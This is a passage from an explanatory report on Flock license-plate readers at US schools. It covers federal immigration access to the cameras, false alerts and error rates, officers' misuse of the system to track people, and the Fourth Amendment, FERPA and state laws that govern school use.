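Researchers at the University of Washington call this "front door" access. They found that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had also opened their networks to the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. In a "side door" search, like those in Carrollton, a local officer searches for federal agents. The researchers also found what looked like "back door" access, in which the Border Patrol searched the networks of at least ten police departments that hadn't explicitly authorized it.

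Huffman's decision came during a trial that Flock was running with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency. According to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), the trial lasted from May 9 to August 24, 2025. Flock had let Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), then a branch of ICE, test the system from March 3 to May 1 that year. Earlier trials involved the FBI, the National Park Service and other federal agencies.

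Langley had denied that Flock had federal contracts, but in August 2025 the company admitted the CBP trial to a Denver television station. Langley then acknowledged both Homeland Security trials in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), saying they were meant to help fight human trafficking and fentanyl. "We clearly communicated poorly," he wrote. He also conceded that Flock hadn't created separate permissions for federal users. That may explain the back-door searches, since Flock removed federal agencies from the statewide and national lookups the same month. The company says all its federal trials have ended and it won't run new ones.

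### What Flock says, and what a district can now block

Flock says its customers, including school districts, own their data and decide who sees it. It also says that it has no contract with ICE, that ICE has no direct access to its cameras or data unless the agencies that control the data deliberately allow it, and that sharing with federal agencies is off by default. Flock still has some federal customers, including military bases and veterans' hospitals, and other customers can choose to share data with them individually.

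Flock's statements are consistent with everything The 74 found. A Carrollton officer who runs a search on ICE's behalf can pass the results to federal agents without giving them an account. Dave Maass, investigations director at EFF, doubts that customers decide carefully, and compares police agencies that approve sharing requests to grandparents who accept every friend request on Facebook. Somebody in Huffman made the choice Flock describes, but there is no sign that the school board or parents knew about it.

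Since then, Flock has added several controls, which work differently depending on whether a federal agent runs the search or asks a local officer to run it.

| Control | Search by a federal agent | Search by a local officer for a federal agent |
|---|---|---|
| No federal agencies in statewide or national lookups (August 2025) | Possible only if the district shares with that agency individually | No effect |
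| Immigration search filter (nationwide from November 2025) | Blocked if the stated reason is immigration | Blocked if the stated reason is immigration |
| Switch to turn off all federal sharing (January 2026) | Blocked | No effect |
| Choice of offenses for outside searches (announced August 2026) | Depends on the stated offense | Depends on the stated offense |

The immigration filter is the most relevant to Alvin. When an officer gives an immigration reason for a search, the software excludes every network that has the filter on, according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025). Flock turns the filter on automatically in states whose laws clearly prohibit such searches, and administrators can turn it on elsewhere. Flock made it available to all police customers in November 2025, shortly before the period covered by Alvin's logs. Either Alvin hadn't turned it on, or it failed to stop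 hundreds of searches with "immigration" in the reason.

Both the filter and the newer menu of offenses rely on officers to give the real reason for a search. Susie O'Hara, a city council member in Santa Cruz, California, worried that an officer could pick a more "palatable" reason from the menu. Flock says it doesn't log the searches it blocks, so a district would have trouble finding out how often the filter had blocked one.

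*Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*, an Associated Press article by Rankin and Lauer (2026), quotes the ACLU calling most of the August 2026 changes "retreads" of inadequate measures. Required case codes may help auditors more than another menu, but they don't stop an officer with a real immigration case from searching the cameras.

Another change makes outside searches harder to investigate. In January 2026, Flock told customers that their logs of outside searches would leave out names, plates and the reasons officers type in, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search* (2026). Flock said this would protect officers and active investigations, and revealing a plate could warn a suspect. But The 74 identified some immigration searches from reasons such as "I.C.E." and "CBP Investigation",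 and a reporter who requested the same records today might see only a category from a menu.

Immigration enforcement can also use alerts. EFF reported in June 2026 that one of the FBI hot lists available to Flock customers targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. An alert could be more useful to an agent than a search because it arrives while the car is still nearby. A district that doesn't want to help with immigration enforcement therefore needs to check its hot lists as well as its sharing settings.

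### Fear at drop-off

License-plate records from school cameras could be especially useful for finding a person because families drive to and from school on a regular schedule. The news site The 74 reports that immigration agents have targeted families at drop-off and pickup, though it doesn't connect any of those cases to a plate reader.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called immigration searches of school cameras an "egregious end run around the Constitution". She argued that agents need a judge's warrant to enter a school and shouldn't be able to avoid that requirement by searching its cameras. Her union had sued the Trump administration in September 2025, after the administration ended a longstanding policy against immigration enforcement in and around schools.

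Families' fear of immigration enforcement is well documented. More than two-thirds of high school principals said that students from immigrant families had expressed concern about their own or their families' well-being, according to a survey that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in December 2025. The Independent's *Local police are tapping school security cameras to help ICE carry out* reports the survey and the detention of four students from one Minnesota district. Agents detained one of them, a five-year-old, with his father outside their home after preschool.

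How much the cameras add to that fear is much less clear. The survey asked about immigration policy and political rhetoric, and many parents probably don't know that their school has a plate reader or who can search it. A district could ask families, or compare attendance before and after it announced a change in sharing, but no such study appears to exist.

About a week before The 74's report appeared, students in Alvin walked out of class to protest ICE. Parents said the district had given participants in-school suspension and pressed them to identify the organizer, according to Click2Houston's *Parents question Alvin ISD response after students protest ICE actions* (2026). Some also said the district hadn't clearly explained how it would notify them if federal agents came to a school. The district's spokesperson had given The 74 the camera records but didn't respond to repeated requests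 for comment on them.

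## What happens when an alert is wrong or a search is improper?

A false alert does little harm if an officer checks the photograph and sees that the plate doesn't match. Officers have held families at gunpoint when they didn't check, or when the mistake was in something other than the plate reading. Improper searches are harder to notice. In 2026, police departments fired or charged dozens of people accused of using Flock cameras to look up partners, former partners and others they knew.

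### Why alerts are wrong

The simplest mistake is a misread character. In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2 and reported a man's red Dodge Ram as stolen. Officers detained him at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* reports that the man received a $35,000 settlement.

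Plate readers also sometimes misread the state, according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). When that happens, Flock's check that the state matches doesn't help.

Some false alerts come from partial matches. In June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a store in Plymouth, Minnesota. The driver, Joel Feder, an editor at the car site The Drive, was testing the vehicle. He describes the stop in *Flock Says Its Cameras Worked 'Correctly' When Police Tracked and Ambushed Me*. His New Jersey plate was 34 10 DTM, while the plate on the hot list was 34 DTM. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Schneier (2026) quotes Flock's explanation that the system sends such alerts by design, because police sometimes have only part of a plate.

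Other mistakes are in the hot list itself. A stolen car may stay on it after being recovered. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes how officers stopped Brian Hofer and his younger brother at gunpoint in 2018 because their rental car, which had been stolen and recovered, was still listed. In Colorado, a clerk confused two similar plates, and police repeatedly stopped the wrong man's truck. Local officers couldn't take his plate off the statewide list, according to Landes's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*.

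Even a correct match can lead to the wrong person. If a court bars a father from school grounds and the school puts his car on its alert list, the school will get an alert whenever the mother drives that car to pick up their child.

Flock tells officers to verify every alert before acting. How much this helps depends on the mistake:

| What went wrong | Does the photograph show it? | What else to check |
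|---|---|---|
| Misread character or state | Yes, if the plate is legible | – |
| Partial match | Yes | – |
| Recovered car still on the list | No | Whether police still want the car |
| Wrong plate entered | Only if the make or color differs | The original report |
| Right car, wrong driver | Rarely, since most photographs show the rear | Who is driving |

### Measured error rates

Flock's own accuracy figures vary. The company says its cameras correctly capture 93 of every 100 passing plates, according to the Institute for Justice, while *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (Hughes, 2026) cites a claim of 99%. At 20 billion scans a month, those rates would mean 1.4 billion or 200 million errors. Nearly all are harmless, because a misread plate triggers an alert only if the misreading matches a plate on a hot list.

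Flock also says that police flag nine in every million alerts as inaccurate, but ASIS International couldn't verify this. The figure depends on police reporting errors, and many officers probably dismiss a wrong alert without reporting it.

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,000, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). At nine errors per million alerts, that many misreads would require more than 110 million alerts.

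Carscoops (2026) reports that Flock called Roseville unusual because the city had wanted rear-facing cameras, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends, and used older hardware. Flock's cameras normally photograph the rear plate, so height, distance and old hardware seem the more likely causes of the misreads. None of the misreads led to a stop, because Roseville requires officers to verify alerts. The Roseville Police Department says officers also need independent grounds for suspicion before they stop anyone.

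In Los Angeles, the inspector general found errors in the lists of stolen cars. In August and September 2025, officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct plate matches but then learned that the cars weren't stolen. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles in the same period, or about two for every false alert. The data are incomplete because officers recorded no action for most of the plates. The review counted alerts rather than stops, and the alerts came from Axon's in-car cameras, although TechSpot connected the finding to Flock and wrote that police had pulled over 161 innocent people. Flock's customers face the same risk, because an outdated list causes false alerts with any brand of camera.

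Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the Institute for Justice found that regularly made mistaken Flock alerts public. In a typical reporting period, at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert ended with officers releasing the driver because of a data problem. Oak Park ended its contract with Flock in August 2025.

### How many of a school's alerts would be false?

The share of alerts that are false depends on both how many wanted cars pass the camera and how accurately it reads plates. Suppose a school's cameras make 2,000 reads a day and one vehicle in 5,000 is on a hot list. The system detects 95% of those vehicles, and one read in 10,000 produces a false match.

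On an average day, 0.4 listed vehicles pass the cameras, and the system detects 0.38. The nearly 2,000 other reads produce 0.2 false alerts. Over a 180-day school year, the school would receive about 68 true alerts and 36 false ones, so about a third of its alerts would be false.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Vehicles on a hot list | False matches per read | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share false |
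|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 34% |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 | 2 | 84% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 5% |

The share of alerts that are false rises as much when wanted cars become ten times rarer as when the software makes ten times as many errors. A figure like Roseville's 71% could therefore partly reflect how few wanted cars pass the cameras.

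At a real school, probably far fewer than one in 5,000 passing cars are wanted. Flock's figures imply about one stolen car per million scans. At that rate, with one false match in 100,000 reads, the school would get a false alert about every 50 school days and a correct stolen-car alert about once in three years. Adding plates to the hot list would increase both false and correct alerts, because there would be more plates for a misread to match and more cars to find.

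The example also counts an alert from an outdated entry as true, because the camera read the plate correctly. If a third of the correct matches were for cars nobody was looking for anymore, more than half of all alerts would be wrong.

Many of the same cars come to a school every day, so the same mistake may recur daily. The cameras misread a 9 on one Roseville driver's plate as an 8 at least six times, and a police supervisor joked about having memorized the plate. A student with such a plate could set off a false alert every morning. Staff might then start dismissing alerts without checking them and miss a real one.

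### When police act on a false alert

By July 20, 2026, the Institute for Justice had found 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers led police to innocent people. About a third were machine errors, and the rest were human. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake. The institute's list later grew to 36 incidents in 20 states, including Roseville, where police stopped nobody. The true number is probably higher, since the count relies on news reports and court records.

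Police commonly draw their guns in these cases because they often treat a suspected stolen car as dangerous. In Los Angeles, officers used "high-risk" tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. In a high-risk stop, officers typically call for backup, draw their weapons and order everyone out of the car.

No incident on the list is described as happening at a school, but several involved teenagers or children:

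- Española, New Mexico, July 2023: officers entered incorrect information into the system and detained a teenager at gunpoint.
- North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, May 2024: officers misidentified a vehicle after an alert and detained a teenager at gunpoint.
- Aurora, Colorado, August 2020: a plate reader misread a minivan's plate, and officers held a woman and four children at gunpoint.
- Morristown, Tennessee, June 2024: a Flock camera read the letter O as a zero, and a three-year-old watched officers detain her grandparents at gunpoint.

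The same kind of stop in a drop-off line would put many more children near drawn guns.

Searches by vehicle description can also lead police to the wrong car. In San Diego in November 2025, officers were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. Flock's software found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles from the crime. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. Alfa Romeos are fairly rare in the United States, and a search for a more common car, such as a gray Honda, could match several in one student parking lot.

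After the Plymouth stop, Flock said that people must enter plates correctly and verify alerts. Roseville's experience suggests this can work, but police in Plymouth tracked the Range Rover for days and still missed the extra two digits. A school could require staff to check the photograph and confirm with whoever made the entry before anyone approaches a car.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

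In August 2026, a police officer in Kentucky was arrested on suspicion of using plate readers more than 2,000 times to track his ex-girlfriend, according to Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026). That week, police in Katy, Texas, said they had fired an officer accused of following his ex-wife for months. The former officer faces charges of stalking and misuse of official information, according to ABC13's *Former Katy police officer terminated after misusing Flock cameras to track ex-wife* (2026).

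The Institute for Justice keeps a database of such incidents. It had 170 entries in late August, 57 of them in Georgia, according to *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026). By October it had 279. Some entries are wrongful stops or unauthorized data sharing rather than personal searches. The database's rapid growth doesn't show that misuse has become more common, because many of the newly discovered searches are a year or more old. Gioino reports that The Washington Post counted nearly 50 cases of officers accused of or charged with misuse.

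Police departments learned about the searches in several ways:

- Colleagues. In Athens, Georgia, another officer reported a man who was later fired over searches for his ex-girlfriend, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia officer fired, accused of misusing Flock Safety system to track ex-girlfriend* (2026).
- Internal audits. One in Little Rock, Arkansas, found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in ten days. Another caught the Georgia school resource officer suspended over searches of relatives and coworkers.
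- Reporters. Journalists at TCPalm noticed odd patterns in a Florida sheriff's audit data, which led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.
- Victims. A Massachusetts woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer discovered his searches on the website Have I Been Flocked.

Teenagers can also be targets of improper searches. The Institute for Justice reports that a Georgia police chief tracked his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. A school camera would help someone do this because it shows when a parent or student driver arrives and leaves.

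### What an audit log can catch

Repeated searches are easy to find in an audit log. The Katy officer's alleged 2,000 searches over 11 months come to about six a day, and anyone who sorted the log by plate would probably have noticed them. An auditor can also look for searches by someone who was off duty or should no longer have had access. In Akron, Ohio, an officer was able to keep searching while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old.

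Other misuse is much harder to detect. One search may be enough to locate someone, and it looks ordinary if the officer enters a plausible reason. An Indianapolis officer is accused of using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the log would have shown the colleague's name. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy ran ten searches as a favor to a coworker who had no access.

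Someone independent also has to review the search logs. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned after allegedly tracking his ex-wife and telling other officers to do the same. In Los Angeles, where officers type their reasons for searching into free-text boxes, the inspector general found that inconsistent entries made misuse harder to identify. The department reviewed search terms every month, but mainly to check compliance with policy, and it had published only one formal audit, in 2022.

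School districts also have trouble reviewing outside searches, because Flock now leaves names and plates out of those logs. If an officer in another county searched for the same teacher 2,000 times, a district in the national lookup would see 2,000 entries, but only the officer's own department could tell that they all concerned one person.

Flock encouraged police to audit themselves as part of its August 2026 changes. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice (2026), called the changes "window dressing" and argued that understaffed departments can't review their logs effectively. He wants courts to require warrants for searches. Langley told Gioino that Flock's job is to give communities better tools and help hold people accountable for misuse.

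### Flock employees and children's video

Flock employees have also used customers' cameras. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that sales staff opened cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, to demonstrate Flock's technology to police departments elsewhere. Those cameras were at a school, a playground, a pool and a Jewish community center. The staff also opened a camera in a room where children do gymnastics. All of these were video cameras connected to the city's Flock system, not plate readers.

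Jason Hunyar, a resident, obtained the access logs through a public records request. He accuses Flock of spying on children in *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* The logs show that at least two Flock employees opened the community center's cameras on several dates in 2025, but not why or for how long. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense* notes that the system recorded when someone started watching a video stream but not when they stopped.

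Flock confirmed the access but denied any inappropriate conduct. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Dunwoody belonged to a "demo partner program" and had authorized selected employees to demonstrate new products, as quoted on the discussion site Hacker News. The company agreed to stop using Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations and to hold future ones in more public places, according to PulseAugur's *Flock accessed sensitive cameras, including children's gymnastics room, for sales demos*. The city renewed its contract with Flock.

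The city's permission doesn't mean parents knew about or agreed to the demonstrations. A school district that connects video cameras to Flock could prohibit such demonstrations in its contract and ask for a record of every time an employee opens a camera.

### Security flaws

Some of Flock's Condor video cameras were exposed on the internet. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes 404 Media journalists who watched the cameras film children on a playground swing set and zoom in on a woman walking her dog. The cameras can also zoom in on faces, so the exposure was more intrusive than a leaked photograph of a license plate. It is unclear whether anyone outside Flock has checked that all the feeds are now secure.

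In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called for a federal investigation of Flock, accusing it of "negligently handling Americans' personal data", according to *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras* (Belanger, 2025). That same month, a researcher reported finding the access token on Flock's servers.

Sometimes officials don't know who controls a camera. In August 2026, Millcreek, Utah, removed a Flock camera from city property because officials couldn't find out who had installed it or who could see its data, the Institute for Justice reports. St. Lucie County, Florida, had the same problem with several cameras two months later.

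## What does the law require of schools that use plate readers?

No federal law specifically covers license plate readers, so what a school district may do with them depends mostly on state law. Washington bars public agencies from collecting plate data at schools. Texas has no general law on how long police may keep plate data or with whom they may share it. Thousands of outside agencies searched data from the eight cameras in the Alvin, Texas, school district. The Constitution and the federal student-records law apply in both states, but lawyers disagree about what they require of schools that use plate readers.

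### Why police can photograph a plate without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including public schools. Since Katz v. United States (1967), courts have mainly asked whether officials intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a license plate, because states require drivers to display it so that others can identify the car.

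The Supreme Court extended this reasoning to a whole journey in United States v. Knotts (1983). Police had used a radio beeper to follow a drum of chloroform to a cabin. The justices held that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another. By that logic, a camera that photographs the gray Honda at 7:41 records only what an officer standing at the gate could see.

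Carpenter v. United States (2018) gave opponents of plate readers a better argument. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records.

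Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a long record of someone's locations reveals much more than any single location does, including the person's family, political and religious ties. He also noted that phone companies keep these records for everyone, so police can trace the past movements of someone nobody suspected at the time. Plate readers make the same kind of search possible. But Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it didn't cast doubt on conventional tools such as security cameras. And a plate reader records a car only when it passes, whereas a phone goes almost everywhere its owner does, including indoors.

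In Commonwealth v. McCarthy (2020), police had used four plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow a suspected drug dealer. Massachusetts's highest court held that four cameras at two places didn't reveal enough to count as a search. It said that enough cameras in enough places would, but didn't specify a number.

### The Norfolk case

Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 plate readers. Two area residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, arguing that police need a warrant to use them. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times (about 3.5 times a day) and Arrington's 325 times (about 2.4 times a day), according to WHRO (2026). Both rates are far lower than the 101 daily location points in Carpenter.

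On January 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled for the city of Norfolk without a trial. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the judge reasoned that using the cameras isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment because they don't capture the whole of a person's movements. The judge wrote that in Norfolk, at least, "the answer is: not today", leaving room for a different result as the technology develops.

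The ruling was a clear win for Norfolk, but not the "definitive legal win" that Flock Safety's *Federal Court Confirms License Plate Readers Are Constitutional* (2026) calls it. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one depended on how much Norfolk's cameras recorded.

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states. Their lawyers set out the case on April 13 in *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). A week later, the ACLU and EFF filed a brief supporting them. They argue that plate-reader systems combine location data, much of it about people nobody suspects of a crime, in sprawling, interconnected databases (ACLU, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, 2026).

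A 2021 Fourth Circuit decision may help the residents. The court ruled eight to seven against a Baltimore program in which planes photographed about 90% of the city during the day. People appeared only as dots, and the planes couldn't follow them overnight, but the majority held that police could still work out who they were and where they had been. Norfolk can answer that its plate readers record only a few points on a route, while the planes recorded the whole route.

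Another federal judge took a harsher view in October 2026, ruling that plate readers amount to a dragnet surveillance system, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026).

A school district that searches only its own cameras faces little risk from any of these arguments. The Honda's ten reads a week at the school gate show little more than when the student came and went. The constitutional risk grows when school police also search other networks, as Buford's did in some of their residency checks. If courts begin to require warrants for long location histories, those searches will be much harder to defend than searches of the gate camera alone.

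### Can school staff search more freely than police?

In New Jersey v. T.L.O. (1985), the Supreme Court held that school staff must obey the Fourth Amendment but don't need a warrant or probable cause to search a student. They need reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will show the student has broken the law or a school rule, and the search must not go further than the suspicion justifies. The case began in 1980, when a teacher caught a 14-year-old girl smoking in a school bathroom. An assistant vice principal searched her purse and found cigarettes, rolling papers, marijuana and a list of students who apparently owed her money. The Court upheld the search.

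If photographing a license plate isn't a search, a school doesn't have to meet even this looser standard to do it. If it is a search, T.L.O. would be a poor fit, because the assistant vice principal suspected one girl, whereas a camera photographs every car. A school would do better to rely on Vernonia School District v. Acton (1995), which allowed random drug tests of student athletes without suspicion. The Court weighed the intrusion on students against the school's need. Photographing a plate is far less intrusive than a urine test, so the school would probably win.

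T.L.O. is more useful for judging how staff use stored reads. Suppose an assistant principal reasonably suspects that the senior with the Honda leaves campus at lunch against the rules. Checking that week's reads from the parking lot would be easy to justify, but searching a month of reads from across the city, including those from the camera beside the medical clinic, would go well beyond the suspicion.

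T.L.O. was also a case about students, and parents in the pickup line aren't under a school's authority in the same way. The justices didn't settle what standard applies when staff search with the police or at their request. Many courts have since let officers stationed in schools use the looser standard when they are doing the school's work. Washington's Supreme Court refused to do so in State v. Meneses (2012), where a city police officer had searched a student's locked backpack at school. A district therefore can't assume that T.L.O. covers a search by its police, and the case would be an especially weak defense for a nationwide search of a parent's plate.

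### When does a read become a student record?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, covers schools that receive federal education money, which includes nearly every public district. It lets parents see their child's education records and ask the school to correct them. The school generally needs a parent's written consent before it discloses information from those records that identifies the child. These rights pass to the student at 18, so some high school seniors hold them.

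FERPA covers education records, which must be "directly related to a student" and maintained by the school or someone acting for it. Flock could count as acting for a district when it stores the district's plate reads. But if the city police own the camera at the gate, the reads are police records and FERPA doesn't apply.

FERPA also exempts the records of a school's law enforcement unit, which can be a police department or a security guard whom the district has officially designated as the unit. The unit must have created the record at least partly for a law enforcement purpose, and must keep it itself. The exemption doesn't cover a copy in the principal's office or a record that the unit made only for another purpose, such as school discipline. FERPA also continues to protect information from a student's file after the school office gives it to officers.

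Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a read of a student's car is an education record. Anyone with the school's parking permit list can identify the student from the plate, which suggests that the read is an education record. But the camera records all cars alike, and the system soon deletes the read, which makes it less like a document in a student's file. Courts have split on a similar question about security video. In 2005, a New York court held that a high school's surveillance video wasn't an education record because the school had recorded it to keep the building safe and secure. In 2015, a Utah appeals court held that footage of a fight in a school hallway was an education record.

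Under the US Department of Education's guidance, whether a photo or video is an education record depends on context, such as whether the school uses it to discipline a student. By analogy, a plate read that nobody looks at probably isn't an education record, but it becomes one when an assistant principal saves it to prove that a student was late. If school police run the cameras for security, the exemption for law enforcement records would probably cover their own copy even if the school's copy is an education record.

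Whether FERPA covers an entry on a hot list of barred parents depends largely on what the district writes in it. A father's plate marked "barred" may be a record about him alone, but an entry that includes his daughter's name and a custody order from her school file is directly related to her. FERPA lets both parents see a child's records unless a court order or other legal document specifically takes that right away, so the father might be able to demand a copy of the entry. He couldn't do so under FERPA if school police had created the entry for security and kept it to themselves.

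One of Flock's sample alerts reads "Suspended Student Entered Campus". The information that a student is suspended normally comes from the student's disciplinary file, which is an education record. Sending the alert to city police would disclose that information, so the district would need consent or an exception, such as the one for health and safety emergencies. That exception might cover a suspension for threatening to shoot someone, but almost certainly not one for vaping.

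Whether FERPA treats the results of a residency check as an education record depends mainly on the officer's purpose. If school police search a mother's plate only to decide whether her son may stay enrolled, the results are probably an education record. She could then see the plate reads, explain that she works nights as a nurse, and ask for a hearing if the district refused to correct a misleading record. If officers are investigating a false enrollment form as a crime, their file is exempt, but a copy they send to the enrollment office is not. A family may have no FERPA rights if the district runs the check before the child's first day, because the law covers only students who are or have been in attendance.

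Families also have little power to enforce these rights. The Supreme Court held in Gonzaga University v. Doe (2002) that individuals can't sue under FERPA. Families can complain to the Department of Education, which can withhold a school's federal money but has rarely, if ever, done so.

### How state laws differ

State laws set much clearer limits. When Washington's legislature approved its law in March 2026, at least 23 other states already had rules on plate readers, according to Government Technology's *Washington State Is Poised to Rein in License Plate Readers* (2026). These four states show how much the rules vary:

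| State | Longest retention | Sharing with other states | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (2026 law) | 21 days, with exceptions | Agencies elsewhere can't have direct access | Mainly serious crimes, stolen cars, missing people and wanted people |
| Virginia (2025 law) | 21 days, with exceptions | Mostly prohibited without a court process | Criminal investigations, missing or endangered people, stolen or wanted vehicles |
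| Illinois (2023 law) | No general limit | Only after the other agency promises in writing not to use the data for certain purposes | No use in enforcing immigration law or other states' abortion laws |
| Texas | No general limit | No general limit | No general limit |

Virginia's rules would stop a school police department from joining the national lookup, as Alvin did, but not necessarily from using plate readers to check residency. Lying about a child's address to enroll them in a Virginia school is a minor crime, so an officer with reasonable suspicion of a particular family might have a lawful purpose for a search. Routine checks of every family wouldn't meet the reasonable-suspicion standard.

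Illinois relies on the honesty of outside agencies. An officer in another state can sign the promise and then search for someone on behalf of immigration agents, with little chance that anyone in Illinois will notice. The law also didn't prevent Flock's trial program with federal agencies from reaching Illinois cameras. In August 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that Flock had broken the law by giving Customs and Border Protection access.

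Virginia and Illinois wrote their laws for law enforcement agencies. It is less clear what those laws require of a district where principals or building managers run the searches, as happens at Oconomowoc High School in Wisconsin.

In Texas, a district's own policy and its contract with Flock are the main limits on keeping and sharing plate data. A new state law is unlikely before the legislature's next regular session, which begins in January 2027.

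A Georgia law in effect since 2018 allows police to keep plate data for up to 30 months, about 30 times longer than Fulton County's schools promised to keep theirs. A Georgia district could still follow the law and keep more than two years of scans of a student's license plate.

Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed stricter rules. A Michigan bill would require local police to delete plate reads after 14 days and get a warrant for searches unrelated to active criminal investigations or missing people, according to Michigan Public's *Bipartisan push grows for stricter rules on license plate reader cameras* (2026). A California bill would prohibit police from signing contracts that give federal and out-of-state agencies access by default, News From The States reports. This ban would have been relevant in Oxnard, where Flock had enabled nationwide searches that the police hadn't chosen.

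### Washington's ban at schools

Washington may be the only state that specifically restricts plate readers at schools. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) bars public agencies from collecting plate data at elementary and secondary schools. The ban also covers places of worship, food banks, courts, and certain health care and immigration facilities. It took effect on March 30, when the governor signed the bill, and has no exception for school boards that want the cameras.

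Washington's ban on plate readers covers school buildings, adjacent parking lots used mainly for the school, the "immediate surroundings" of both, and access to them. The ban almost certainly applies to school districts, because the law's definition of a local agency includes special purpose districts and other local public bodies. This means neither a district nor the city police could put a plate reader at the entrance to a school's student parking lot.

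A camera on a public road near the school is a harder case because the law doesn't give a distance for "immediate surroundings". A camera aimed at the school driveway from across the street would probably be illegal. One at an intersection three blocks away would probably be allowed, even if most families pass it every morning. Colleges aren't on the list. Private schools aren't public agencies, so they can run their own cameras, but public agencies need a warrant to obtain the data.

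Other parts of the law let school police search reads from cameras away from school only for a vehicle involved in a felony or gross misdemeanor, a stolen car, a missing or endangered person, or someone wanted on a warrant for one of those crimes. A residency check would be legal only if the suspected lie about where a student lives amounted to a felony or gross misdemeanor. A suspension alone wouldn't justify putting a student's plate on a hot list.

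An alert alone doesn't justify a stop. Officers must either have independent grounds for suspicion or compare the plate with the photograph and confirm by other means that it is on an authorized list. This check would catch a misread plate like the one in Toledo, but not a recovered car still on the list. To reduce outdated entries, agencies must check for updates to their lists at least once every 24 hours.

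Washington state's law lets authorized Washington agencies directly access one another's systems, but federal and out-of-state agencies can't. Goldstein-Street (2026), in *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*, describes the law as a little stricter, writing that agencies can't share the data except in court proceedings. Flock has to turn off unauthorized sharing by default and can't use a software update to change an agency's sharing settings without the agency's knowledge or consent.

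The legislature also gave the rules stronger enforcement than FERPA has. Deliberate misuse is a gross misdemeanor, and people harmed by a violation can sue for damages. Agencies must record every search, including its purpose and case number, keep the records for two years, and audit them annually. Plate reads are exempt from public records requests, but the audit records aren't. Agencies must partly redact plates and other identifying details in them, but reporters could still investigate the stated reasons for searches, as The 74 did in Texas.

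### What Congress might change

On September 23, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on Flock. One witness, Lindsey Isaacs of Florida, had spent 13 days in jail because her car was the same model as one police were looking for, according to *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026). A week later, Hawley introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act. On October 2, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley released the Ban Flock Act. Both bills also cover other companies' plate readers.

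Seets described both bills as proposals on November 9, and there is no sign that either has come to a vote since. Smalley reported in October that congressional leaders might not make time for votes after the November elections. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Hawley's bill would let a school district keep its cameras but change how it uses them:

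- The district could keep reads for no more than 10 days. It would then have at most about 16 reads of the Honda from the school gate, compared with a little over 40 under a 30-day limit.
- Officers would need written approval before each search, and supervisors would have to audit searches regularly.
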